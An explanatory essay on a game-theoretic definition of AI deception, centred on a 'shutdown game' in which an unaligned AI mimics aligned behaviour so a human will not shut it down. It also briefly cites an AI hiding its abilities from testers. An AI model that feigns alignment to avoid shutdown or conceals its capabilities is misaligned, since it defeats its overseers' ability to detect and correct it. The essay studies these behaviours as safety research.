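# Deception as a failure to signal the truth: truthful policies, signalling incentives and the cost to the target

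## Games in which behaviour carries information

In game theory, a signalling game has two agents, one of whom knows something that the other can learn about only by watching what the first does. For example, a job applicant knows how able she is. The employer does not, but can see whether she has a degree. Economists and biologists use such games to work out when an agent's behaviour reveals or hides what the agent knows. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses games of this kind to define what it means for one agent, in particular an AI system, to deceive another.

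The signaller is the agent whose behaviour may carry information, and the target is the agent who sees that behaviour and then decides. The signaller's private information is its type. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), an encyclopedia entry that uses the terms "sender" and "receiver", traces the subject to two models. In Michael Spence's model, able workers acquire education to distinguish themselves from less able ones, which works because education is easier for able workers. In Amotz Zahavi's model, a strong deer grows oversized antlers, which show potential mates that it can bear the handicap. Any act can be a signal, not only a statement, as long as the target sees it and different types have different reasons to perform it.

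A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does, possibly at random, given what it observes. "Take a degree if able, otherwise don't" is a policy for the applicant, and "pay graduates more" is one for the employer. Every outcome gives each agent a payoff, a number for how much the agent wants that outcome, and agents rank policies by their average (expected) payoff. A policy is a best response if no other policy has a higher expected payoff against the other agents' policies. The agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so that U_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ U_i(π′_i, π_−i) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i, where U_i is agent i's expected payoff, π_i is its policy and π_−i stands for the policies of everyone else. An equilibrium outcome need not be good, and many games have several equilibria.

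What the target can learn from an action depends on the policy behind it. Suppose that half of all applicants are able, that every able applicant takes a degree, and that half of the less able ones take one too. Among a hundred applicants there are then 75 graduates, 50 of them able, so a graduate is able with probability two thirds. This is Bayes' rule at work:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action)

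Here P(type) is the prior, the probability of the type before the target has seen anything. A degree would prove that an applicant was one of the more able if none of the less able applicants took one. If all of them did, the probability that an applicant with a degree was one of the more able would remain one half.

In a separating equilibrium, signallers of different types behave differently, so the target can work out the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike, so the target learns nothing. Sobel points out that there are also intermediate cases, where some types share a signal and others do not.

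In a pooling equilibrium, every type of signaller performs the same action, so all other actions have probability zero. If the target observes one of those other actions, it cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because the calculation would involve dividing by zero. Nash equilibrium also places no limit on how the target would respond to an action that never occurs. Yet that response may be what sustains the pooling, since each type chooses the common action partly because of how the target would respond to a different one.

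### Influence diagrams

Games are usually drawn as trees that branch at every move, and these trees grow very quickly. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) proposed a more compact diagram, extending to several agents one that decision analysts already used for a single decision-maker. An earlier symposium version, Koller and Milch (2001), introduces it with a dispute between neighbours. Alice is considering building a patio, which would be worth more to her with an ocean view, but Bob's tree blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

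In the diagram, ovals stand for chance events (the tree falls sick, the tree dies), rectangles for decisions (poison, call the doctor, build), and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a chance or payoff node means that the variable depends on the one where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable where the arrow starts when it chooses. Bob doesn't know about the poisoning, so there is no arrow from Alice's first decision to his. More generally, private information appears as an arrow from a variable to one agent's decision but not to another's.

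Koller and Milch also used the diagrams to work out whose policy an agent needs to know in order to choose well. In one of their examples, a small card game, the first player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the second player sees only whether the first player bet. The second player also needs to know the first player's policy, because a bet is evidence of a good card only if the first player tends to bet on good cards. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, later matched paths in these diagrams to four patterns of reasoning that give an agent cause to care about its decision, one of which is signalling.

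In Koller and Milch's work, the arrows show only which probabilities depend on which. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the arrows a stronger, causal reading and calls the resulting models "causal games". Probabilities alone let one ask how likely the tree is to die given that it looks sick, but causal arrows also let one ask what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, or what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Ward and colleagues need the causal reading because they compare what a target does with what it would have done in other circumstances.

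Ward and colleagues note that their models have no explicit representation of beliefs, such as a node for them, so one can reason about beliefs only through their influence on what the players do. Beliefs are still implicit in the mathematics, since a target who best responds acts as if it had applied Bayes' rule. But the prior, the policies and the observation together determine the result of that calculation, so the models cannot represent an agent who is wrong about the game.

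The simpler models assume that every agent starts from the same correct picture of the game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) instead gives each agent its own diagram of the game, which includes its picture of the other agents' diagrams. In the paper's example, a human tests an AI for honesty, but the AI believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and will deploy only a weak system. The human can in fact see how capable the AI is. The AI might then hide its abilities, get caught in the falsehood and never be deployed. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the one the AI imagines.

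### The shutdown game

Ward and colleagues adapt their running example from a well-known game in Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). In the original, a man who is either a wimp or surly eats breakfast while a second man watches. The second man wants to fight him only if he is a wimp. Wimps prefer quiche and surly men prefer beer. According to *Cho and Kreps* (2013), a blog post about the article, the man is surly with probability 90%, and he gets one point for having his favourite breakfast and two for avoiding the duel. A wimp therefore has a reason to drink beer, because avoiding the duel is worth more to him than eating quiche.

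In the shutdown game the signaller S is an AI and the target T is a human. Chance first draws the AI's type V, which is 1 (aligned with the human's preferences) or −1 (unaligned), each with probability one half. The AI sees its type and chooses D_S, which is 1 if it helps humans and −1 if it does not. The human sees that choice but not the type, and chooses D_T, which is 1 for leaving the AI running and −1 for shutting it down. The payoffs are

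U_S = V·D_S + 10·D_T for the AI, and

U_T = V·D_T for the human.

An aligned AI likes helping and an unaligned one dislikes it, but both care ten times as much about staying on as about whether they help. The human wants to run aligned systems and shut down unaligned ones. In this game, helping matters to the human only as evidence of whether the AI is aligned. The AI's payoffs are as follows.

| | Helps, left running | Helps, shut down | Doesn't help, left running | Doesn't help, shut down |
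|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 11 | −9 | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned AI | 9 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

Suppose first that the AI follows its tastes, helping if it is aligned and not otherwise. Ward and colleagues call this the naive policy. The AI's behaviour then reveals its type, so the human's only best response is to run the AI if and only if it helps. The human always gets 1. The aligned AI gets 11, but the unaligned AI gets −9 when it could have got 9 by helping, as the table shows. If the human plays this way, the AI's best response is to help whatever its type.

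Because the AI's policy has changed, the human's best response may have changed too. If both types always help, seeing an AI help doesn't change the probability that it is aligned, which stays at one half. Running it gives the human ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0 on average, and shutting it down also gives 0. The human is indifferent, so "run it if and only if it helps" is still a best response. The part of the rule that deals with unhelpful AIs doesn't affect the human's payoff, because there are none. "Always help" and "run it if and only if it helps" are therefore best responses to each other, so the pair is a pooling Nash equilibrium. Compared with the naive policy, the AI's expected payoff rises from 1 to 10 and the human's falls from 1 to 0.

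The unused half of the human's rule gives the unaligned type a reason to help. If the human left every AI running, the two types would act differently, and the human would then do better by responding to that difference. A separating equilibrium is impossible at these payoffs. If one action kept the AI running and the other got it shut down, both types would choose the first, because staying on is worth 20 points more than shutdown and taking their preferred action is worth only 2.

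The same arithmetic supports a mirror image of this equilibrium, in which no AI ever helps and the human shuts down any that does. This looks odd because the human has no obvious reason to treat help as a sign of misalignment. Cho and Kreps addressed equilibria like this by restricting what the target may conclude from an action that never normally occurs. Under one such restriction, the intuitive criterion, the target rules out any type that could not gain by the unexpected action. An unaligned AI gets 11 in the mirror equilibrium and at most 9 by helping, so the human should conclude that a helper is aligned and leave it running. The aligned AI will then start to help, which breaks the mirror equilibrium. The equilibrium in which every AI helps survives the same test, because the unaligned type is the one that could gain by refusing to help, so it is sensible to shut down an AI that refuses.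 Ward and colleagues use plain Nash equilibrium and leave such refinements to later work, but the equilibrium they analyse is the more credible of the two.

### Why leave beliefs and intentions out?

On the traditional view, deceiving someone means intending to cause a false belief, so it is hard to say whether the unaligned AI has deceived the human in this equilibrium. The human assigned probability one half to the AI being aligned before it helped and still does afterwards, as the evidence warrants. The model specifies only a policy that maximises a payoff, which does not settle whether the AI intends anything by following it.

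The second difficulty also arises outside toy models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that telling strategic deception from a reflex depends on what the deceiver believes, and that language models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals. A model told about a situation may take the description as a cue to play a role. The paper still ascribes beliefs to models using the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do, but it reports how hard this is to apply in practice.

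*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares current research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers who had raised the apes read sentences into their signing. When Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. Nim's longest "sentence", sixteen signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues see the same risk in the AI research, and ask for controls and for less mentalistic language unless the evidence supports it. They take the possibility of scheming seriously, and criticise the research methods without claiming to settle what AI systems are like inside.

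Biologists who study animal signals have defined deception by what it does, which avoids the need for a view about the signaller's mind. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies one such definition to AI, taken from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal communication. A signal is deceptive if the receiver registers something Y from the signaller, responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is not the case. Kenton and colleagues chose this functional definition because ascribing intent is difficult for existing AI systems and may stay difficult for future ones. They made one change, counting the withholding of a signal as a possible Y, because people expect cooperation from an AI in a way that biologists do not expect it from rival animals.

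The requirement of benefit separates deception from error. In animals, researchers have to estimate benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, whereas the designers of an AI system set its training objective and can inspect it directly. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adopted a similar definition from the animal literature for their experiments, partly because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

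Following Kenton and colleagues, Ward and colleagues stated the functional idea in terms of games. Their test is whether the target acts differently than it would if it could see the truth.

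## Incentives to influence and incentives to signal

A human who leaves an unaligned AI running by mistake has not necessarily been deceived, because the human may lack information that the AI had no way of giving. Besides a mistake by the target, Ward and colleagues therefore require that the signaller's behaviour affects the target's decision, and that it does so through information. They define an incentive for each of these two requirements and use the incentives to define deception.

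### Influence

At a given equilibrium, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if the variable would have been different had the agent played some policy that is not a best response. In symbols, agent i has an incentive to influence X at the equilibrium (π_i, π_−i) if there is a policy π′_i, not a best response to π_−i, such that

X(π_i, π_−i) ≠ X(π′_i, π′_−i) for every π′_−i that is a best response to π′_i.

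Here X(π) is the value of X when the agents follow the policies π. The other agents' equilibrium policies determine whether π′_i is a best response, but the effect of π′_i on X is measured after those agents have adjusted to it.

In the shutdown game's equilibrium in which every AI helps, the human runs an AI if and only if it helps, and so leaves every AI running. Under the naive policy, which is not a best response, only aligned AIs help. The human's only best response to the naive policy is still to run an AI if and only if it helps, but this now means shutting down the unaligned half. The probability that the human leaves the AI running falls from one to one half, so the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision.

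Not every alternative policy would have shown this. Suppose that no AI ever helped. This is not a best response either, since the human would shut every AI down. But once the human had adjusted, a refusal to help would not be evidence of anything, and one of the human's best responses would be to leave every AI running, as at the equilibrium. The definition requires the human's decision to differ under every best response, so an influence incentive can't depend on which option an indifferent target chooses. Only one alternative policy has to meet this requirement, and the naive policy does.

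Ward and colleagues treat two variables as different if there is any positive probability that they are unequal. This definition distinguishes a human who shuts down half of all AIs at random from one who shuts down the unaligned half, even though both shut down AIs equally often. Taken literally, it also makes two separate tosses of the same coin different. Ward and colleagues note that structural causal games, the models that Hammond and colleagues developed, avoid this problem by putting all the randomness into background variables, so one can hold the coin toss fixed and change only the policy.

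### The informed game

An agent can influence another without telling it anything, for example by offering a bribe. To single out influence that works through information, Ward and colleagues compare the original game with the informed game, in which the target observes the fact in question, V, before deciding. This adds an arrow to the diagram from V to the target's decision, D_T. V cannot be a consequence of that decision, since the target would then have to see the result before choosing. The payoffs and the probabilities of chance events stay the same.

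The signaller S has an incentive to signal V to the target T, at an equilibrium π, if

1. S has an incentive to influence D_T at π, and
2. S has no incentive to influence D_T at any equilibrium of the informed game.

In the informed game, the target already sees V, so it can learn nothing more about V from S. If S's behaviour matters in the original game but not in the informed game, Ward and colleagues conclude that it mattered only through the target's beliefs about V. If S's behaviour still matters in the informed game, at least some of its influence works in another way.

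A human who sees the AI's type in the shutdown game does best to run aligned AIs and shut down unaligned ones, so D_T = V whatever the AI does. No change in the AI's policy can alter this, and the influence incentive is gone. The AI therefore has an incentive to signal its type. (At this step the paper's text has the human shutting down aligned AIs. It means unaligned ones, as its own equation D_T = V confirms.)

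The condition covers every equilibrium of the informed game because the original equilibrium may not exist there. It doesn't exist in the shutdown game, because an unaligned AI that the human will shut down anyway gets −11 if it helps and −9 if it doesn't, so it stops helping.

It follows that nobody can have an incentive to signal something that the target already sees (Proposition 1). Suppose the target observes V before each of its decisions. Adding an arrow from V to one of those decisions then changes nothing, so the informed game is the same as the original game. If S had an incentive to signal V at some equilibrium π, then by condition 1 it would have an incentive to influence D_T at π. But π is also an equilibrium of the informed game, where condition 2 rules out any such incentive, so S cannot have an incentive to signal V.

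The result applies only if the target sees V itself, in time for every decision. A score on an alignment test is not the same variable as alignment, so seeing the score isn't enough. If a human decides on Monday whether to deploy an AI and learns its type on Tuesday, the AI may still have an incentive to signal its type on Monday. The proposition also doesn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as bribery, which can work on someone who knows all the facts.

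### Signals that carry no information

In the shutdown equilibrium every AI helps, so the human learns nothing about an AI's type from seeing it help. Yet under the definition, the AI has an incentive to "signal" its type. Ward and colleagues note this and explain that the definition also covers an incentive not to signal.

This is because the definition compares policies, regardless of what the human learns from the AI's actual behaviour. The human would have learned the AI's type under the naive policy and acted on it, but learns nothing under "always help" and acts differently. A definition that required some information to pass from S to T would miss this equilibrium, even though the unaligned AI survives in it only by behaving exactly like an aligned one. The definition does, however, use the word "signal" oddly, since it includes keeping quiet.

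### Four reasons to care about a decision

Pfeffer and Gal had already identified signalling as one of four reasoning patterns in influence diagrams. In their sense, an agent cares about its decision if some choice gives it a higher expected payoff than another. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) summarises the patterns. The AI's decision in the shutdown game fits two of them.

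| Pattern | How the agent's decision comes to matter to it | The AI in the shutdown game |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | It changes the agent's payoff without going through anyone else's decision | Yes, since AIs like or dislike helping |
| Manipulation | It changes another agent's payoff, and so what that agent chooses | No, since the human's payoff doesn't depend on help |
| Signalling | It can convey something the agent knows and the other agent would like to know | Yes, since the AI knows its type |
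| Revealing or denying | It controls whether the other agent finds something out | No, since the human has no other source of information |

In the last pattern, the agent doesn't need to know the fact it reveals or hides. Ward and colleagues have no separate category for revealing and denying. Their definition doesn't require the signaller to observe V, so both count as signalling.

Pfeffer and Gal proved that the list is complete if agents use "well-distinguishing" policies, which treat two observations differently only when the difference matters to the agent. They also proved a partial converse, that wherever one of the patterns appears in a diagram, some choice of payoffs and probabilities makes the agent care. Other payoffs and probabilities may not, because the diagram only records which variables depend on which. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012)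 describes a first player who has the signalling pattern but whose best action is always the same. The second player then learns nothing from that action and should ignore it.

The AI that always helps is such a player. Antos and Pfeffer wanted to make games easier to solve, so for them this is a missed chance to simplify. But in the shutdown game, the simplification would destroy the equilibrium, because unaligned AIs would have no reason to help if the human ignored the AI's behaviour.

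A card game from the 2008 article, simplified here by leaving out a third player, shows the difference between the two approaches. Player A sees a card, which is equally likely to be high, medium or low, and announces a value, truthfully or not. Player B then guesses the card and wins $30 if the guess is right. Whatever the card is, A gets $10 if B guesses high, $5 for medium and $1 for low.

A's announcement fits none of the four patterns. It affects A's payoff only through B's guess, and A's payoff doesn't depend on the card. A therefore has no reason to announce different things for different cards, and B has no reason to listen. Antos and Pfeffer conclude that one can drop A's decision from the game, but acknowledge that doing so loses some equilibria. In one of these, A always announces "high" and B always believes it. B is right a third of the time, as with any other guess, and A gets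 $10 instead of the average of just over $5 A would get if B guessed at random.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, A has an incentive to signal the card at this lost equilibrium. If B believed A's announcements, A would earn less by being honest, so honesty is not a best response. If A were honest, B's only best response would be to believe the announcement, and B's guess would match the card. The guess would also match if B could see the card, whatever A announced. Both conditions therefore hold. A never says "medium" or "low", but B would believe those announcements, which gives A a reason to keep saying "high". Similarly, the unaligned AIs keep helping because the human would shut down unhelpful ones.

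If B instead ignores A and guesses at random, every announcement earns A the same amount, so every policy is a best response and A has no incentive to influence anything. Incentives in this sense are properties of an equilibrium, and the same game can have some equilibria with them and others without them.

### What "incentive" means here

The definition of an incentive to influence a decision doesn't require the signaller to gain from the influence, though the phrase implies this in ordinary speech. The signaller's payoff is used only to establish that the alternative policy is not a best response, and this may be true for reasons unrelated to the target.

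If the AI in the shutdown game doesn't care whether it stays on, so that U_S = V·D_S, it follows its tastes, and the human runs it if and only if it helps. If instead aligned AIs always helped and unaligned ones helped half the time, an AI that helped would be aligned with probability two thirds. The human's only best response would then be to leave every helper running and shut down the rest, so three quarters of AIs would stay on instead of half. This policy is not a best response for the AI, because unaligned AIs dislike helping. In the informed game, the human's decision depends only on the type, as before. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the human and to signal its type, even though it doesn't care what the human decides.

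Under Pfeffer and Gal's analysis, there would be only a direct effect here. All their patterns involving a second agent require that agent's decision to affect the first agent's payoff, and in this variant it doesn't.

Research on the incentives of single agents separates the two meanings. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) says an agent has an instrumental control incentive when it can gain utility by influencing a variable. An impact incentive covers any influence, including side effects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes it as concerning variables that an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise". Ward and colleagues' influence incentive is closer to an impact incentive, so their definition can cover deception that occurs as a side effect.

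A test from *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) helps tell the cases apart. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to another policy when that outcome is guaranteed anyway. In the original shutdown game, an unaligned AI that was certain to stay on would stop helping, because it would get 11 instead of 9. So it helps in order to stay on. The AI that doesn't care about staying on would behave the same way whatever the human was going to do, so by this test it does not intend to stay on. It still has a signalling incentive under the 2022 definition.

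### Influence with a double purpose

The human in the shutdown game cares about help only as evidence. People usually also want help for its own sake, and a small change to the game to reflect this makes the definition fail. Suppose the human also prefers to shut down an aligned AI that doesn't help, perhaps because it wastes electricity. The AI's payoffs stay the same, and the human's are now as follows.

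| | Leave running | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 1 | −1 |
| Aligned, doesn't help | −1 (was 1) | 1 (was −1) |
| Unaligned, helps | −1 | 1 |
| Unaligned, doesn't help | −1 | 1 |

The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because the AI's payoffs and the human's payoffs from AIs that help haven't changed. The unaligned AI avoids being shut down by behaving like an aligned one, and a human who knew its type would shut it down. The AI still has an incentive to influence the human, as the naive policy again shows.

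In the informed game, however, the human uses both pieces of information and runs an AI only if it is aligned and helps. There is an equilibrium in which aligned AIs help, unaligned ones don't, and the human runs only the aligned ones. If the AI switched to never helping, which is not a best response, the human would shut down the aligned ones too. The AI can therefore influence the human even when the human knows its type. Condition 2 fails, so there is no signalling incentive and therefore no deception in Ward and colleagues' sense, which requires one.

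The unaligned AI still escapes shutdown in the same way. The only change is in the human's attitude to an aligned AI that refuses to help, and no AI refuses at the equilibrium. The new preference can also be arbitrarily rare. Suppose the human has it on one day in a million and knows which day it is. On that day the AI's behaviour matters even to an informed human, so some influence remains in the informed game and there is no signalling incentive under the definition.

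The same thing happens with Spence's job applicants if a degree teaches them anything useful. An employer who could see ability directly would still pay graduates somewhat more, so under the definition, a less able applicant who gets a degree to pass as able has no incentive to signal ability.

Ward and colleagues concede that if S's behaviour both signals and influences the target in some other way, it is unclear how to disentangle the two incentives without modelling beliefs explicitly. With Pfeffer and Gal's patterns, we can at least identify both. In the changed game, help affects the human's payoff, so the AI's decision fits manipulation as well as signalling. Antos and Pfeffer describe a similar overlap in a game between an employer and a worker of unknown type, where the worker's effort on a first task can raise the price that the employer offers for a second. They classify the effort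 as manipulation, because a bad worker can pretend to be good and then exploit the reputation, and also as signalling, because a good worker wants the employer to know their type. But their method doesn't measure how much each pattern contributes to the influence.

Two hidden facts can cause the same problem as a double purpose. Suppose the human wants to run only AIs that are both aligned and competent, that each trait has probability ¾ independently of the other, and that every AI helps in order to stay on. An AI has both traits with probability 9/16, so the human runs them all and shuts down any that refuse to help. A human who could see alignment would still have something to learn about competence from the AI's behaviour, and vice versa. Under the definition, there is therefore no incentive to signal either fact. Treating the two traits as a single variable solves the problem here, but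 that doesn't work for the human's wish for help, because it is not a hidden fact.

The informed game can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that only 40% of AIs are aligned, that the AI doesn't know its own type, and that instead of helping, it can pay the human to leave it running. Running an unknown AI is worth −0.2 to the human and shutting it down is worth 0.2, so without a payment the human shuts it down. A payment worth 0.5 raises the value of running it to 0.3, and the human accepts. A human who saw the type would run aligned AIs and shut down unaligned ones, and the payment is too small to change either decision. The influence disappears in the informed game, so the AI has an incentive to signal its type. It even has an incentive to deceive, because the informed human would act differently.

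Yet this AI conceals nothing, because it has no information about its type to give or withhold, and no policy open to it could change what the human believes. The payment works because an uncertain human is easier to sway. An influence that vanishes once the target knows V may not have worked through beliefs about V, so condition 2 doesn't guarantee what Ward and colleagues think it does.

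## Truthful policies and the definition of deception

An AI can have an incentive to signal its type and still be open about it. For instance, the AI that doesn't care whether it stays on acts on its own preferences and helps only if it is aligned. It has a signalling incentive, but the human still runs the aligned AIs and shuts down the unaligned ones, just as someone who knew their types would. Ward and colleagues therefore add a condition to their definition of deception, which concerns what the target does.

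At an equilibrium π*, S has an incentive to deceive T about V (Definition 6) if

1. S has an incentive to signal V to T at π*, and
2. T's decision at π* differs from its decision in the informed game, whichever best response T plays there to the same policies of the other agents.

In the shutdown game's equilibrium, the AI always helps and the human leaves every AI running. A human who faced the same AI but could see its type would shut it down whenever it was unaligned. The AI also has a signalling incentive, so it has an incentive to deceive the human about its type.

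In condition 2, the target learns V but the signaller keeps its original policy. The test for a signalling incentive instead uses the informed game's own equilibria, where an unaligned AI stops helping. Hammond and colleagues distinguish changes that agents know about when they choose their policies, and so can adapt to, from changes that come after the policies are fixed. Condition 2 combines the two, since only the target adapts. The AI behaves the same way in both games, so any difference in the human's decision must come from what the human knows.

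### The same action in every case

As with influence incentives, two decisions differ if there is any chance that they are unequal, so they can differ even if the human runs the same share of AIs in both games.

Another equilibrium of the shutdown game shows why. In it, the AI always helps. The human tosses a coin to decide whether to run an AI that helps, and shuts down any AI that doesn't. The human is indifferent between running and shutting down an AI that helps, so tossing a coin is a best response. An unaligned AI gets −1 on average by helping and −9 by refusing, so it helps.

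Out of a hundred AIs, the human who tosses a coin runs about 50, as an informed human would. But about 25 of those are unaligned, whereas the informed human runs only the 50 aligned ones. The coin-tosser makes the wrong decision about half of all AIs and gets 0 on average instead of 1. If only the average number of AIs run counted, the coin-tosser would be acting as if informed, and the AI would have no incentive to deceive.

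Hammond and colleagues' structural models keep chance in background variables, so we can ask what the human would have done with a particular AI. We use what happened to infer possible values of the background variables (say, that the AI was unaligned and the coin came up heads), change what the human can see, and recalculate the human's decision. In this example, the human runs the AI when deciding by coin toss but shuts it down when informed.

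### Truthful policies

Ward and colleagues also define honesty directly, as a property of the signaller's policy. A policy π_S truthfully signals V to T's decision (Definition 7) if, for every best response π_−S by the other agents,

D_T(π_S, π_−S) = D_T^V(π_−T, π′_T) for some π′_T that is a best response to π_−T in the informed game.

Here D_T^V is the target's decision when it can see V, and π_−T is the policies of everyone but the target, including π_S. In other words, whichever best response the target chooses, it acts as it might have acted had it seen V.

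The definition doesn't mention equilibrium, so it also applies to policies that the signaller has no reason to follow, such as the naive policy in the shutdown game. That policy is truthful because the human's only best response to it sorts the AIs exactly as an informed human would.

"Always help" is not a truthful policy. Running every AI, shutting down every AI and tossing a coin are all best responses for the human, and each is wrong about half of the AIs. The human's indifference between these responses doesn't make the policy truthful, because no rule that treats all helpers alike can sort them by type.

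A truthful policy in this game must let the human tell the types apart. No separating equilibrium exists at these payoffs, so the AI never plays a truthful policy in equilibrium.

A truthful policy doesn't always have to reveal V, though. Suppose there is a third type of AI that is harmless but useless, with V = 0, and the three types are equally common. The human gets V·D_T = 0 from a harmless AI whether they run it or shut it down. Now consider an AI that helps if it is aligned or harmless and refuses if it is unaligned. The human runs every AI that helps, without knowing which of them are aligned. An informed human could make the same decisions, because running a harmless AI is as good as shutting it down, so the policy is truthful.

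This example also shows why the target only has to match *some* best response in the informed game. For an informed human, running the harmless AIs and shutting them down are both best responses. No human could do both, so if the definition required matching every best response, no policy would be truthful, not even one that announced the type explicitly.

### Deception as a failure to signal the truth

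If the signaller's equilibrium policy is truthful, the signaller has no incentive to deceive (Proposition 2). A truthful policy makes the target act as if informed under every best response by the other agents. Those agents play best responses at the equilibrium, so the target acts as if informed there. This violates condition 2 of the deception incentive, which requires the target's decision to differ from every informed best response.

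An AI can have a policy that is not truthful and still have no incentive to deceive. In the version of the shutdown game where the human dislikes aligned AIs that refuse to help, the AI that always helps is not truthful, because an informed human would still shut down the unaligned ones. But its behaviour would also matter to an informed human, so it has no signalling incentive and therefore, under the definition, no incentive to deceive.

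Theorem 1 rules out such cases by assuming a signalling incentive. In a two-player game, if S has an incentive to signal V to T at an equilibrium, then S has an incentive to deceive T about V if and only if S's policy is not truthful.

Proposition 2 gives half of this, since an incentive to deceive implies that the policy isn't truthful. Ward and colleagues argue the other half by contradiction, but the same steps work as a direct proof. Suppose S has a signalling incentive and no incentive to deceive.

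1. Condition 2 must be the one that fails, so at the equilibrium T acts exactly as it would under some best response in the informed game.
2. T therefore already gets the highest payoff it could get by seeing V, given S's policy.
3. All of T's best responses in the original game have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the worse ones would not be best responses. Each of them therefore earns as much as T could get by seeing V.
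4. T could follow any of these policies in the informed game too, by ignoring V. No policy there earns more, so each of them is also a best response there.
5. However T best responds to S in the original game, it is therefore playing a best response of the informed game, which is what it means for S's policy to be truthful.

In the shutdown game, the argument stops at step 2 because the human gets 0 at the equilibrium but would get 1 if informed.

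The proof depends on how much the target would gain by seeing the fact. Decision analysts call this the value of information, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it for diagrams with one decision-maker. A fact has value if adding an arrow from it to the decision, as in the informed game, raises the highest attainable payoff. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades. Knowing an applicant's high school improves the prediction, but knowing their gender doesn't, because gender has no effect on grades in the example.

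The idea fits a two-player game once the signaller's policy is fixed, because the target then faces an ordinary decision problem, though Everitt and colleagues don't apply it to deception. The signaller's policy is truthful exactly when seeing V would be worth nothing to the target. If the target always acts as if informed, it gains nothing by seeing V. Conversely, if it would gain nothing, all its best responses match informed ones, by steps 3 to 5. Seeing the type is worth 0 to the human under the naive policy and 1 under "always help".

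With Theorem 1 in hand, Ward and colleagues restate their definition for two players. S has an incentive to deceive T about V at an equilibrium (Definition 8) if

1. S has an incentive to signal V to T, and
2. S's policy does not truthfully signal V to T.

This is equivalent to the original definition (Proposition 3). If S has no signalling incentive, condition 1 is not met in either version. If S has one, the second conditions are equivalent by Theorem 1.

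On this version, deception is a failure to signal the truth, so S can deceive without saying anything false, or anything at all. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this sets a high standard for truthfulness, but think it may be desirable where safety is critical. The original condition 2 concerns only what the target does at the equilibrium. But they point out that, by the theorem, if this condition fails while S has a signalling incentive, S's policy is truthful whichever best response the target chooses.

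### Why every best response?

A target that is indifferent between several options might by chance choose the one that an informed target would choose. If one such match were enough, whether a policy counted as truthful would depend on how the target broke the tie. Ward and colleagues require a match under every best response, so truthfulness depends only on the signaller's policy.

With two players, ties between the target's best responses do not matter. Tied responses earn the same, so if one earns as much as an informed target could get, they all do. Checking one best response is therefore enough, which is why the equilibrium definition and the definition of a truthful policy agree.

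Ward and colleagues note that with a third player, a policy may signal the truth at the equilibrium but not under other best responses. They don't give an example, but there is one in Skyrms (2008), *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. The game has four states, which we can take to be equally likely, and two senders who each see part of the truth. The first sees whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and signals red or green. The second sees whether the state is odd or even, and signals blue or yellow. A receiver sees both signals and chooses one of four acts. Exactly one act is right in each state, and all three players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

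At the best equilibrium, both senders report what they see and the receiver combines the reports, so the receiver is always right. Let S be the first sender and V the state. If S always sent red, the receiver would be right at most half the time, no matter how the second sender and the receiver adapted. If the receiver could see V, it would choose the right act whatever S did. S therefore has a signalling incentive, but it has no incentive to deceive, because the receiver already acts as if it had seen V.

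Yet S's policy is not truthful. Suppose the second sender always signals blue and the receiver pays attention only to S. Both are best responding, since the second sender can't gain by changing signals that the receiver ignores, and the receiver can't gain by listening to a sender who always signals the same thing. But the receiver now has to guess between two states and is wrong half the time, whereas an informed receiver would never be wrong.

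So S has a signalling incentive, no deception incentive and a policy that isn't truthful, a combination that Theorem 1 rules out for two players. The proof fails here at step 3. With two players, all the target's best responses to S give the target the same payoff, but here the receiver gets 1 if the second sender cooperates and ½ if it doesn't.

If we applied Definition 8 to this game anyway, S would count as deceiving a receiver who never makes a mistake. S could not avoid this by being more open, because it already reports everything it sees, and whether the receiver learns the rest depends on someone else. Proposition 2 still holds with any number of players, because a policy that signals the truth under all best responses also signals it at the equilibrium.

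### Truth in a reversed code

Suppose that an AI in the shutdown game helps if it is unaligned and refuses if it is aligned. This policy is truthful, though common sense might call it misleading, because the human has learned what each action indicates. The human's only best response is to run an AI if and only if it refuses to help, which means running every aligned AI and no unaligned one.

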